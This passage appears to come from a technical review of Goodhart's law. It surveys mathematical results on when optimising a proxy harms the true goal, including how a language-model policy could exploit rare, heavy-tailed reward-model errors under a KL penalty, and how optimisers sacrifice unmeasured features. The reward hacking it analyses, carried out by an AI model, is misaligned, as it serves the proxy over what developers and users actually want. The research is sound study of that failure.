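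They construct such a policy by leaving the original almost unchanged and making extreme rewards slightly more common. Suppose that, with the Pareto error from the table, the new policy raises the probability of an error above 1,000 from one in a million to 1%. The average proxy score rises by about 20, and the KL divergence is 0.08 nats. If the policy instead raises the probability of an error above a million from 10^−12 to 10^−5, the score again rises by about 20, but the KL divergence is only 0.00015 nats. In both cases the true value stays at its baseline average, because the policy favours these options only for their errors. With a light-tailed reward, a small KL divergence allows only a small change in the average.

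The result applies to language models because each chosen token is added to the text and the reward depends only on the finished text. Kwa and colleagues prove that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper bound, the true value achieved by the best policy under a KL penalty grows without limit as the penalty shrinks.

The heavy-tail theorem proves only that bad policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that in ordinary training with a fixed penalty, the reward and the KL divergence are more likely to both grow, possibly along with the true value. They expect more trouble when a developer holds the KL divergence at a set level. A model can then raise its average reward by making its rare exploits more extreme, and offset the added KL divergence by letting the quality of its ordinary answers fall back towards the baseline.

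A bounded reward prevents the problem but can cause another. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a capped reward would give a trading system no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* recommended a different penalty, the chi-squared divergence, for which Laidlaw and colleagues have proved a bound on the gap between proxy and true reward. Chi-squared averages the squares of the probability ratios, so it penalizes a large increase in a tiny probability much more severely. The penalty is about 100 for both policies above, so the more extreme policy does not receive a smaller one. The drawback is that it also prevents a model from becoming much more likely to do anything the original rarely did, including things the original did well.

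To see whether real rewards have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. Starling's rewards were approximately normal on 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat, as were the smaller model's on strings of random tokens. Starling's rewards on 30,000 random strings were harder to classify, and one plot had an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

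Random samples reveal little about extreme values, so they also searched directly for token sequences with high rewards. The highest-scoring sequence had a reward of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and Llama would produce it with a probability of about e^(−1340). A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time would increase average reward by about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. In the Pareto example, a KL divergence of 0.08 nats was enough for an increase of 20.

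This is fairly good evidence that these two models did not have the exploits the theorem describes, or at least none that this search method could find. It is weaker evidence about reward models in general. There are more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and the search covered very few of them. Light-tailed rewards also don't strictly imply light-tailed errors, since a heavy tail in the error could cancel one in the true value, though Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely.

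If errors were light-tailed and independent, the true objective should never fall, but it has fallen in experiments with language models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of the true value.

### Errors that depend on the true value

Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped the independence assumption in two cases. In the first, the goal and the error are jointly normal with mean 0. The goal has variance a, the error has variance b, and their covariance is c. When a is larger than b, the expected goal among options with a proxy score above a high threshold m is approximately

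(a + c)/(a + b + 2c) × m.

The expected goal therefore still grows without limit. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the factor is 0.67 for independent errors, 0.60 for c = 0.5 and 1.00 for c = −0.5. Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that a positive covariance is bad for the goal, because error then makes up more of any given score. This holds at a fixed threshold, but if the optimiser keeps a fixed share of the options, the order reverses in this example, because a positive covariance also spreads the proxy scores further apart. The expected goal is then proportional to 0.82 for independent errors, 0.95 for c = 0.5 and 0.71 for c = −0.5.

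The condition that a exceeds b guarantees that a + c is positive. Without it, the factor can be negative, and optimisation can then make the goal arbitrarily bad even though neither tail is heavy. But a + c is also the covariance between goal and proxy over the baseline distribution. A proxy with a negative factor would be negatively correlated with the goal before any optimisation, and nobody would choose it. So if everything is jointly normal, a proxy that looks useful at the start remains useful under any amount of selection.

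Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case shows how much this depends on the normal distribution. The goal G is exponential with mean 1, so its minimum is 0. The error's distribution depends on G, with larger errors tending to occur in options with a low goal. Across all options, the error exceeds x with probability (η/x)^(b−1), where η is the smallest possible error and b now sets the thickness of the tail. They prove that the expected goal among options scoring above m is approximately (η/m)^(b−1), so it falls to its minimum as m grows. This is net harm, and it can occur even when the proxy's baseline correlation with the goal is above 0.99, as it is for η = 0.1 and b = 4. For these values, we calculate that options scoring above 10 (about one in 20,000) have an expected goal of 10.7, while those scoring above 20 (about one in eight million) have an expected goal of only 0.4.

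A larger b means a lighter error tail, and the formula shows that the goal then falls faster as the threshold rises, even though a lighter tail is safer in the independent case. Among options with an error above x, the expected goal is exactly the probability of such an error. A lighter tail makes an error of a given size rarer, so only options with an even lower goal are likely to have one. With η = 1 and a threshold of 100, the expected goal is 0.0001 for b = 3 and 0.00000001 for b = 5. These numbers are also the shares of options that pass, so the same threshold is a much stricter selection when b = 5. If the share is fixed instead, the tail makes no difference once selection is strong enough for errors to dominate. The top one in a hundred million has an expected goal of about 0.00000001 for either value of b. Under milder selection the lighter tail is safer. By our calculation, the top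 one in ten thousand still has an expected goal of about 4 for b = 5, compared with 0.0001 for b = 3.

Selecting by a proxy can do harm even when the proxy's error is unbiased. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every value of the goal, but has a thicker tail at lower values. As selection on the proxy becomes stronger, the expected value of the goal goes to minus infinity.

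Thomas suggested that something close to the reassuring result might survive without independence, provided the error was light-tailed at every value of V. Kwa and colleagues test a similar idea with a simple example. V is standard normal, and the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 if V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. An option with a very high score is then almost always an ordinary one with a huge error, because a V that large is much rarer. They give the limit of the expected true value as 0, but it should be 1, because a normal error favours the highest V in the range where errors occur. Their main point still stands. If the same error applied to every option, the expected true value would grow without limit, so making the proxy perfectly accurate for the best options makes the outcome of strong selection worse.

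Thomas's suggestion fails outright when we move the noisy range to V between −2 and −1. We calculate that the expected true value is about 1.6 at a threshold of 2, which 3% of options pass, about 0.5 at a threshold of 3, and about −1.0 at a threshold of 4, which one option in 1,800 passes. It approaches −1 as the threshold rises further. The error is unbiased and normally distributed, but it causes both a downturn and net harm because it occurs only among bad options.

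### Proxies that fail in particular regions

A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* praised its use of mathematics but considered it implausible that a proxy's failures would behave like independent noise. People choose a proxy because it works in ordinary circumstances, and the reviewer worried that it may stop working elsewhere. Smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world with far more lifelike dummies than people. An expert can normally judge a research proposal, but perhaps not one written to manipulate the expert. The reviewer also noted that the post does not explain the distribution its options are drawn from, and guessed that it might represent a preference for simple options.

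Thomas and Kwa had conceded part of this in the post. They expected elaborate plans to vary more in their true quality and also to be harder to judge, which would make V and X dependent. In the discussion they said that extremal failures were probably more important overall, but that they had set out to model regressional ones. Their result still shows that a downturn doesn't require the proxy to fail in any special region.

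Majka and El-Mhamdi only partly answer the objection about independence. Their second case confirms that dependence can turn a harmless return to the baseline into net harm. However, the error in their model depends only on how good an option is, while the error in the reviewer's examples depends on what kind of option it is. A happy person and a dummy differ in more than their true value, and a model with only two numbers per option can't represent those other differences. The jointly normal case is even further from the objection, since its relationship between proxy and goal is the same everywhere.

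They leave open the second objection, about the source of the options, because they too start from a given distribution and condition on a high score. The source matters because the thickness of a tail depends on both the proxy and the baseline. The same Starling reward model gave rewards that looked normally distributed on Llama's texts but ambiguous on random tokens. For best-of-n with a language model, the baseline is the model's own output, which one can sample. Nobody has specified a baseline for "all possible research plans", so whether the errors are heavy-tailed there has no definite answer yet.

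El-Mhamdi and Hoang also built a small simulation in which the error comes from a wrong assumption about the world. A program recommends content to a user over 100 rounds, and the user's taste drifts towards whatever the program has shown. The proxy and the goal use the same formula for satisfaction, but the proxy is calculated for a user who is much less easily influenced than the actual one. Across 100,000 versions of the program, the correlation between proxy and goal was 0.8. The version with the best proxy score had a true score of 986, while the best available true score was 56,539.

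They attributed the failure to the feedback between program and user, and found that the errors appeared heavy-tailed. The scoring formula probably contributes to the heavy tails, because it awards up to 100,000 points for a single round in which the recommendation almost exactly matches the user's current taste, and a slightly wrong belief about the user is enough to miss that match.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) draws a much stronger conclusion from these theorems. It argues that harmful over-optimisation is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, because the conditions for a good outcome are narrow and nobody can locate the turning point in advance. It therefore calls for a limit on how far developers optimise such systems. The theorems support caution about a proxy whose errors nobody has studied, but they don't show that harmful over-optimisation is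 the default. They only derive what follows from a given joint distribution of value and error, and researchers would have to measure how often real proxies have a dangerous one.

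## Limited resources and random decision problems

A proxy's error can depend on the true value without anyone designing it that way. If a company has a fixed number of working hours, the hours it spends on what the proxy measures can't go to what the proxy leaves out. Past some point, a higher proxy score means less of everything else. The Gaussian random functions imposed no such tradeoff, so the proxy score stayed equally informative however high it went.

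### A budget and a proxy with missing features

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe the state of the world with L numbers, one for each feature that people care about. The true value and a cost function both rise with every feature. A state is feasible only if its cost is at most zero, so improving any feature uses up resources. Each feature has a lower bound. The proxy includes fewer than L features and rises with each one it includes. The optimiser may take any route through the feasible states, as long as the proxy eventually reaches its highest feasible value or grows without limit.

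Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its lower bound there. If one omitted feature were still above its bound, lowering it slightly would free resources without changing the proxy. The optimiser could then use those resources to increase a feature that the proxy includes, which would raise the proxy, so the process can't have finished.

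Driving a feature to zero doesn't by itself prove harm. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives an example with two features, x and y, whose sum can be at most 5. The true value is x + 2y and the proxy is y. The optimiser drives x to zero, but this also maximises the true value, because a unit of y counts the same toward the limit as a unit of x and adds twice as much value.

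Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's numerical example is a system that recommends content. Its four features are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true value is their sum. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and screen space. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy. Revenue is easy to measure, while well-being is extremely hard. In the published plot, the true value rises, levels off and then falls quickly. The same happens for every pair of features the proxy could contain.

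The system starts from a chronological or random ranking, with high diversity and well-being. We chose start values to fit this description, and the table follows the example from those values as the optimiser moves along the budget limit.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
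| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.1 |

The true value changes direction because each further point of revenue lowers diversity by more than the one before. The loss is a seventh of a point at the start, one point in the middle row and seven points by the fifth row. Net harm appears only in the last 1% of the proxy's range, where the optimiser removes all the remaining diversity and well-being for a gain of 0.14. An observer who watched only the proxy would see progress slow down there, which many people would read as a sign that the work was nearly done.

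Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also ask when the loss has no limit. Their condition, which Neth calls Compactness, is that for every level u, the set of feasible states with true value at least u, ignoring the lower bounds, is closed and bounded. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction either exceeds the resource limit or brings the true value below u. They prove that this condition holds exactly when, for every such proxy and every u, a low enough bound on an omitted feature guarantees that the true value ends at or below u.

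The argument resembles the earlier one. Among the feasible states worth at least u, one has the highest proxy score. If the bound is low enough, the optimiser can start from that state and raise the proxy score by reducing the omitted feature a little further. Any optimiser that reaches the highest feasible proxy scores therefore ends in a state worth less than u.

Their recommender example doesn't quite fit this theorem. Each feature's cost is its square, so a feature at −3 uses as much of the resource as one at 3, and the optimiser has no reason to push diversity below zero. If the proxy is the plain sum of two features, the true value ends at 14.1 however low the bounds are. The example still shows a downturn, and net harm whenever the true value starts above 14.1, but the loss is limited.

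### Two features worked through

Neth's main example has two features that can't go below zero, which he suggests thinking of as happiness, x, and beauty, y. The true value is x + y, the proxy is x, and the budget is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

The best feasible state has both features at about 3.32 and a true value of 6.64. Optimising the proxy instead leads to y = 0 and x = log₂ 19, or about 4.25, so the true value is also about 4.25. This is a net harm if the starting state was (3, 3), which has a true value of 6, but an improvement if it was (2, 2), which has a true value of 4.

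The route also matters. Suppose the optimiser first raises x alone until it has used up the budget, and only then reduces y. From (3, 3) the true value climbs to 6.58 before it falls to 4.25. From (2, 2) it climbs to 6, at x = 4 and y = 2, before it too falls to 4.25. Neth counts the second case as one in which the proxy does no damage, because the true value ends higher than it started. In the terms used here it is a downturn without net harm, and stopping when the budget ran out would have kept a gain of 2 instead of 0.25.

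Local search isn't needed for the fall. Suppose we draw states evenly from the whole feasible region and select them by x. Over this baseline distribution, the proxy's correlation with the true value is about 0.6 and the average true value is about 3.8. For a given x, y is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and log₂(20 − 2^x), so the average true value at that proxy score is

x + ½ log₂(20 − 2^x).

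This is 4.8 at a score of 3, 5.1 at 3.7, 5.0 at 4 and 4.25 at the highest score, so best-of-n produces a downturn here too. Neither feature has a heavy tail, since both lie between 0 and 4.25. The downturn happens because the feasible region narrows to a point where x is highest, and y is low in every state there.

### Which conditions predict harm

Neth argues that Compactness is in one way too weak and in another too strong to explain proxy failure. It is too weak because it holds in the two-feature example, yet the optimiser still raises the true value from its start at (2, 2). The theorem guarantees harm only if the lower bounds are low enough, and the bound of zero here is too high. By our calculation, lowering the bound on y to just −0.3 would bring the final true value to 3.96, slightly below the starting value of 4.

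Compactness is too strong because it excludes every true objective that has a lower bound. Every feasible state is at least as good as that bound, and the feasible states extend downwards without end. Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1 and ranks all states exactly as before. The optimiser makes the same choices, which rank just as low, but Compactness no longer holds. The objection is fair against Compactness as an account of harm in general, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell set out to characterise unlimited losses, which can't occur when the true objective has a lower bound.

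Neth proposes two other conditions:

- Minimal Balance: in every feasible state with the highest true value, at least one omitted feature is above its lower bound.
- Actual Balance: some omitted feature is above its lower bound now, and every feasible state with that feature at its bound is worse than the present one.

Minimal Balance guarantees that the best state by the proxy isn't the truly best state, because the first theorem puts every omitted feature at its bound and no truly best state has them all there. The proxy's best state may still be better than the present one. Actual Balance rules this out, so together with the theorem it guarantees net harm. It doesn't guarantee a downturn after initial gains, because the true value may fall from the first step. Neth gives the example of a university department that maximises its number of publications. A slight drop in the papers' significance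 may be acceptable, but if their significance fell to the minimum, no number of papers would make up for it.

These conditions classify the examples better than Compactness does. Minimal Balance holds for both starts in the two-feature world. Actual Balance holds for (3, 3), where the best state without beauty is worth 4.25 and the present state is worth 6, but it fails for (2, 2). Replacing x + y with the bounded version doesn't change these results, because Actual Balance depends only on how the true objective ranks states, and Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best.

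The improvement has a drawback, because Actual Balance is nearly the conclusion itself. The theorem shows that the omitted feature will reach its minimum, and the condition adds that this would be worse than the present. We still have to judge whether a real proxy omits such a feature. Neth thinks this is plausible because the world is already somewhat balanced and there is usually some reason for how things are. An experimenter can check the condition before running anything, but a company that can't measure the omitted feature would have to guess.

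These results all concern the final state. Neth stresses that they don't show how soon the true value falls, because the model doesn't restrict the optimiser's speed or route. He also proposes two measures of how much is at stake. One is the gap between the best true value and the true value after optimising the proxy, which is about 2.4 in his example. Finding out and maximising the true objective is worthwhile if the value given up to do so is less than this gap. The other measure is the gap between the present true value and the final one, which is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2).

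### Protecting the omitted features

The simplest remedy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper is to forbid the optimiser from changing the omitted features. In Neth's example, y then stays at 2 or 3, every gain in the proxy is also a gain in the true value, and the true value ends at 6 or 6.58, where the earlier routes peaked. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that protecting a large set of features that nobody has listed is difficult.

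Another remedy is to change the proxy during the process. The sensitivity of a feature is the increase in true value from a small improvement, divided by the increase in cost. In the recommender example, this equals 1 divided by twice the feature's value. At our starting point it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for the other two, so the designers' proxy contains the right features at first. When all four features reach 5, their sensitivities are equal, and trading one feature for another no longer increases true value.

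Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a proxy made of the most sensitive features improves the true value in some neighbourhood of the current state. The guarantee requires an optimiser that reduces omitted features only when doing so increases the proxy. Without that assumption, the optimiser might destroy much diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the safest policy in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. They also combine the two remedies by including the most and the least sensitive feature in the proxy at each step and holding all the others fixed. If the true value has diminishing returns and the costs don't, this leads to the best feasible state.

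Neth objects that people use proxies because they can't measure everything, but this procedure requires them to know the sensitivity of every feature in every state. He prefers a weaker rule: optimise the best available proxy, stop when things get worse, and look for a better proxy. This requires only a sense of whether the true value is rising or falling. He notes that even this can be hard to judge, since the damage may be delayed or have another cause.

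### Decision problems as polytopes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume the optimiser can move freely among the feasible states. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) studies problems in which the optimiser must act one step at a time. At each step it is in one of finitely many states, such as the squares of a board, and chooses an action. The state and the action determine the probabilities of the next state, and the optimiser collects a reward. A discount factor γ per step makes later rewards count for less. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

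The problem itself limits what is feasible, since a robot can't be on two squares at once. Each policy determines how often the program will take each action in each state, with later visits discounted at the same rate as later rewards. A policy's expected total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by its reward. The lists of frequencies that policies can achieve form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners. Each corner belongs to a policy that never randomises. With S states and A actions, the polytope has S(A − 1) dimensions, so it has two dimensions for two states and two actions, and 784 for a 14 by 14 board with five actions.

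A reward function is then a direction in this space, and optimising it means moving as far as possible in that direction. Karwowski and colleagues remove any part of each reward that no policy can affect, then measure the distance between two rewards as the angle between their directions. If the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically. If the angle between the proxy and true rewards is below 90°, a step directly along the proxy's direction also raises the true reward.

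A small case of our own shows where the trouble starts. It has one state and a single choice among three actions.

| Action | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Y | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Z | 0 | 0 |

A policy is three probabilities that add up to 1, so the polytope is a triangle with a corner for each action. The angle between the rewards is about 29°. A policy that chooses at random has a true reward of 0.53. From there, the steepest increase in the proxy comes mainly from lowering the probability of Z. This takes the policy to the edge between X and Y, with probabilities of about 0.53 and 0.47, and raises the true reward to 0.79. The probability of Z is now zero, so the only way to raise the proxy further is to move along the edge towards X. This adds very little proxy reward and lowers the true reward to 0.6.

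In Karwowski and colleagues' general explanation of downturns, the path follows the proxy's direction inside the polytope until it hits a face. It then has to turn, and the new direction may lead away from the true reward. This can happen only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to the face. In the example these angles are 29° and 5°. In a larger problem with many faces, the path may turn many times. Karwowski and colleagues prove that on a path of steepest ascent, each turn can only reduce the proxy reward gained per unit of distance. The path therefore points less and less in the proxy's direction, and the risk that the true reward will fall grows with optimisation pressure.

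A small change in the proxy can have a large effect because full optimisation ends at a corner. As the proxy moves away from the true reward, the final policy stays at the same corner until the angle between them passes a critical size, and then it jumps to another. If X's proxy reward in the table were 0.89, the policy would end at Y, with a true reward of 1. At 0.91 it ends at X, with a true reward of 0.6. Neth's curved budget has no corners on the part where more x means less y, so there the best state shifts gradually as the proxy's weights change.

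Karwowski and colleagues demonstrate the jump in a problem with two states and two actions. They compare two proxies, one of which lies halfway between the true reward and the other. Only the more distant proxy produces a downturn, because only its path ends at a different corner from the true reward's. (Their text has the two angles the wrong way round, as the published reward tables show.)

### How often a random problem produces a fall

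To estimate how common downturns are, Karwowski and colleagues generated problems of four kinds:

- Gridworlds with sides of 2 to 14 squares, where the program can move in four directions or wait, and two opposite corners end the run.
- Cliff worlds with sides of 2 to 9 squares, where a move next to the bottom row has a 50% chance of ending in a fall.
- Random problems with 2 to 512 states and 2 to 4 actions, in which chance determines where each action leads.
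- Trees of depth 2 to 9 with two branches at each fork, where half of the end points finish the run and the others lead back to the root.

The rewards were random as well. In most problems, final states had rewards between 0 and 1 and all other states between −1 and 0. Squares on the cliff could have rewards as low as −5. In some gridworlds, a random path from one corner to the other carried no penalty, but leaving it did. For each problem, the experimenters drew two such reward functions and set between 10% and 90% of the entries to zero. One function was the true objective. The proxies were ten blends of the two, ranging from almost entirely the true function to almost entirely the other.

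They then optimised each proxy at 27 levels of pressure, using two methods that start close to random behaviour and become stricter. One gives a bonus for randomness and gradually withdraws it, and the other chooses actions with probabilities that depend more and more sharply on their expected proxy reward. They counted a fall whenever the true reward under full pressure was lower than its peak, which happened in 19.3% of 30,400 cases.

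The figure shows that a downturn can occur without anyone placing a bad option by hand. But it includes falls of any size, and most seem to have been small. In a separate set of random problems where only the discount factor varied, the fitted average fall was between 0.3% and 1% of the distance between the worst and the best policy, counting cases without a fall as zero. The measure also can't distinguish a downturn from a decline that begins at the first step, and it includes no comparison with the starting policy, so we can't tell from it how often the proxies caused net harm.

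The angle between the rewards mattered most among the properties varied one at a time. Larger angles led to larger falls, with a correlation of 0.29, and to earlier peaks. Programs that gave more weight to the distant future did slightly worse. The number of states made no significant difference, which is weak evidence that the problem does not disappear in larger environments.

### Stopping early

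If we know that the true reward lies within some angle θ of the proxy, we can tell when the next step becomes risky. Let φ be the angle between the next step and the proxy. The true reward could then be up to φ + θ away from the step's direction. If this exceeds 90°, at least one reward that we haven't ruled out would fall. Karwowski and colleagues turn this into a rule, which is to stop as soon as

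(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's reward vector),

where the distance and the length are those within the space of the polytope. The left side needs only the proxy and the visit frequencies, so the rule never consults the true reward. For steepest ascent, the left side never rises again once it has dropped, and they prove that the rule then picks the point on the path with the best worst case.

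In the example with three actions, the length of the proxy is 0.78 and sin 29° is 0.48, so the threshold is 0.37. The move away from Z gains 0.78 per unit of distance, which is above the threshold. The slide along the edge would gain only 0.07, so the rule stops at the edge and keeps the true reward at 0.79.

The same case shows how caution can reduce the true reward. Suppose the true rewards of X and Y are swapped, to 1.0 and 0.6. The angle to the proxy is now only 18°, but the threshold of 0.24 is still above 0.07. The rule stops at the edge with a true reward of 0.81, while continuing would have reached the maximum of 1.

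In the experiment, the rule prevented every fall. For both ways of applying pressure, the table gives the average share of the true reward that the rule lost compared with optimising the proxy fully.

| Environment | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Random problems | 10% |
| Trees | 20–21% |
| Gridworlds | 29–31% |
| Gridworlds with a free path | 41% |
| Cliff worlds | 44% |

The losses varied widely around the averages. In half of the random problems the loss was about 0.1% or less, but in some problems of every kind it was almost total. Karwowski and colleagues call the size of the losses somewhat surprising. Even in the cases with a fall, the rule usually lost more than it saved. According to the line they fitted to those cases, stopping early helped on average only where the fall exceeded about a fifth of the distance between the worst and the best policy. They recommend the method where avoiding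 a downturn is essential, but on these figures it would be a poor default.

The rule also needs a reliable estimate of θ. If the real angle is larger than the estimate, the result can be as bad as with no rule at all. One could estimate θ from the amount of data behind a learned reward, or from occasional expert judgements of the true reward. Another proposal is to have the rule trigger a request for a better proxy instead of ending the run. This provably reaches the best policy if each request brings the proxy closer to the true reward and the proxy's error shrinks to zero.

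### Deleted features, blended rewards and fixed limits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make a proxy by deleting features from the true objective. Real proxies often take a different form, such as a quantity that nobody values but that tends to accompany something people do value. Neth points out that the first theorem covers this case too, because its proof doesn't use the assumption that the true value rises with the proxy's features. If the true value is x alone and the proxy is y, optimising y drives x to its minimum. But the model has no baseline distribution, so it can't represent the correlation that led people to choose y. The theorem applies equally to a proxy people chose after years of checking and to one they picked at random.

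Blending two random rewards gives the proxy a definite relation to the true objective, but the second reward is independent noise, as in the models with random errors. The 19.3% figure depends partly on how the ten proxies were spread between the true reward and an unrelated one, and many of them are proxies that no engineer would accept. Proxies that people write for a task also fail in more systematic ways than a random blend does.

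Both environments fix the limits in advance. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, extra advertising revenue can't pay for moderators who would improve the community's well-being, because the budget stays the same whatever the optimiser achieves. The model also assumes that features compete at the limit. If a measured feature can't rise unless an omitted one rises too, for example because tired staff stop producing, then protecting the omitted feature helps the optimiser raise the proxy. The experimenter also chooses the starting point. In Neth's example, starting from (2, 2) leaves some resources unused, so the true value rises by 2 before any trade-off is necessary. From a Pareto-optimal point, where no feature can improve without another getting worse, even the first gain in the proxy requires a trade-off.

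## The nail factory as a causal network

In the 2019 post *Constructing Goodhart*, John Wentworth looked for a model in which optimising something close to the goal gives a worse result than not optimising at all. He accepted John Maxwell's argument that maximising a proxy still helps when its error is unrelated noise of constant size, so he did not expect random functions to produce such a result without much stronger assumptions. He instead proposed a causal network that connects a factory's inputs to the value of its output.

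### Bottlenecks and parallel nodes

A causal network consists of variables, called nodes, and arrows between them. An arrow from one node to another means that changing the first can directly change the second. The arrows never form a loop, so the formal name is a directed acyclic graph.

Wentworth's example is an old story, possibly a joke, about a Soviet factory. The planners judged it by the number of nails it made, so it made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The proxy is the number of nails, and the true objective is their total economic value. In his simplified network, inputs such as the number of machines and the shape of the mould affect this value only through three middle nodes: the number, size and strength of the nails. Anyone who knew these three could work out the value without knowing the inputs.

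A *bottleneck* is a node that lies on every path from the inputs to the true objective. If the number of nails were a bottleneck, no input could change the value without changing the number. Wentworth concludes that such a proxy would work, which is correct as long as more nails always mean more value. If buyers need only 500 nails and have to pay to store the rest, the value falls beyond 500 even though the number is still on every path.

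A *parallel node* affects the true objective by a path that does not pass through the proxy. The size and strength of the nails are parallel to their number. Whether they cause trouble depends on which input the manager changes. Buying another machine affects the value only through the number of nails, so the number is a good guide to how many machines to buy. A smaller mould produces more nails but also smaller ones, and a manager who looks only at the number will miss the loss in size.

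Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's optimiser trades features against each other directly. In Wentworth's network the optimiser changes inputs, so the same proxy can be safe for one decision and unsafe for another. A factory could keep using the nail count when ordering machines but judge its moulds another way.

### Eighty units of steel

We can locate the failure using invented numbers. Suppose the factory has 80 units of steel. A nail of size s uses s units and is worth s² up to size 4. Larger nails are worth 16, because buyers have no use for the extra size. This example ignores strength. At the start, the factory makes nails of size 4 and wastes half its steel.

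| Stage | Steel used | Nail size | Number of nails (proxy) | Total value (true objective) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 4 | 10 | 160 |
| No more waste | 80 | 4 | 20 | 320 |
| Smaller mould | 80 | 2.5 | 32 | 200 |
| Smaller still | 80 | 2 | 40 | 160 |
| Smallest | 80 | 1 | 80 | 80 |

The factory makes the first ten extra nails by ending the waste, which increases the number of nails without changing their size. The downturn begins with the 21st nail because all the steel is now in use, and the factory can make more nails only by making them smaller than size 4. Halving the size doubles the number of nails but divides the value of each by four, so the total value halves. Net harm begins after the 40th nail, when the total value falls below the original 160. By the last row, the number of nails has risen eightfold and their total value has fallen to half the original.

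A factory that had already eliminated its waste would start from the second row. Its value would fall from the first step, which is net harm without a downturn.

### Random settings and Pareto-optimal points

Wentworth doubts that optimising a node near the objective in a random network with random settings would lead to a failure, at least right away. A random mould is as likely to be too large as too small. If it is so large that the factory makes giant, useless nails, a smaller mould makes the nails both more numerous and more useful.

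The steel example supports him when optimisation pressure is light. Many factories that waste nothing, with mould sizes spread evenly between 0 and 8, have an average value of about 191. If every factory shrinks its mould by 10%, the average rises to about 193. It peaks at about 194 when they shrink their moulds by 18%, drops below its starting level at about 31%, and falls to 160 when they halve them. Random settings therefore delay the failure here but don't prevent it. Someone who tested only small changes would conclude that the proxy was harmless.

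Wentworth argues that real systems seldom start from random settings, because people have already made the easy improvements. A business would call number, size and strength its key performance indicators. If a change improves one of them without hurting the others, everybody agrees to it. If it helps one and hurts another, the sales department argues with quality assurance and they settle on a compromise that probably isn't the best one. Wentworth therefore expects most real systems to start from a Pareto-optimal point, where no indicator can improve without another getting worse, but not from the best such point.

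Under Pareto-optimality, any gain in the proxy must make at least one other objective worse. Wentworth writes that it will harm all of them, which is too strong. He adds that the true objective may still improve for a while. A factory with a perfectionist culture may be making too few nails, so pressure for a higher count would help until the factory passed the best compromise.

In the steel example, the perfectionist factory could be one that wastes nothing and makes 10 nails of size 8, worth 160 in total. This is Pareto-optimal in number and size, because making more nails would mean making them smaller. Yet making more nails by shrinking them to size 4 doubles the total value to 320, after which it falls as in the table. The wasteful factory goes through the same nail counts and values, although it did not start from a Pareto-optimal point. So a downturn can happen without a Pareto-optimal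 start. In this example, such a start only makes size fall from the first step and doesn't make the downturn come sooner.

A commenter who signs as Miguel offered a smaller model with no network. The goal is x + y, subject to x² + y² = 2, and the proxy is x because y is hard to measure. The goal reaches its maximum of 2 when x and y are both 1. Maximising x instead gives x = √2 and y = 0, where the goal is about 1.41. This is a version of the limited budget in which every option uses the whole budget.

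Someone replied to him that nobody in that world would have a reason to choose x as a proxy. If the options also include everything inside the circle, raising x improves the goal until the system reaches the boundary, so people see x work before it stops working. When x and y can't be negative, the correlation between x and the goal is 0.20 if the options are spread evenly along the arc, and 0.59 if they are spread evenly over the whole quarter disc. An environment that contains only Pareto-optimal points therefore leaves out the experience that would lead someone to trust the proxy. A better design would have two stages, the first with room for improvements that require no trade-off, so that people learn to trust the proxy, and the second at the boundary.

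### Components that nobody tracks

Wentworth's case for a Pareto-optimal start assumes that people notice when they can improve one component without making another worse. This is plausible for nail size if the quality department measures it. If nobody measures it, the factory can miss such an improvement for years. The assumption is therefore weakest for the components that a proxy could damage without anyone noticing. It is strongest for components that somebody already watches, and that person is likely to object if the proxy makes them worse.

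Even visible waste can persist. *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment with soccer ball producers in Sialkot, Pakistan. The researchers invented a cutting technology that wastes less material and gave it to a random subset of the producers. It had clear net benefits for nearly all the firms, but after 15 months few had adopted it. The researchers attribute this to the way firms typically pay cutters and printers, which is by the piece. These workers gained nothing from saving material, and the new technology slowed them down, at least initially. In a second experiment, they offered one cutter and one printer per firm about a month's wages for showing the owner that they could use the technology, and adoption rose significantly.

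*Does Management Matter?*, by Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, reports something similar from Indian textile plants. Better management practices raised productivity by 17% in the first year by improving quality and efficiency and reducing inventories. A lack of information seems to be the main reason the firms hadn't adopted these practices earlier, and competition had not driven the badly managed firms out of business. Several indicators that matter to any factory improved together, so these plants were some way from a Pareto-optimal point.

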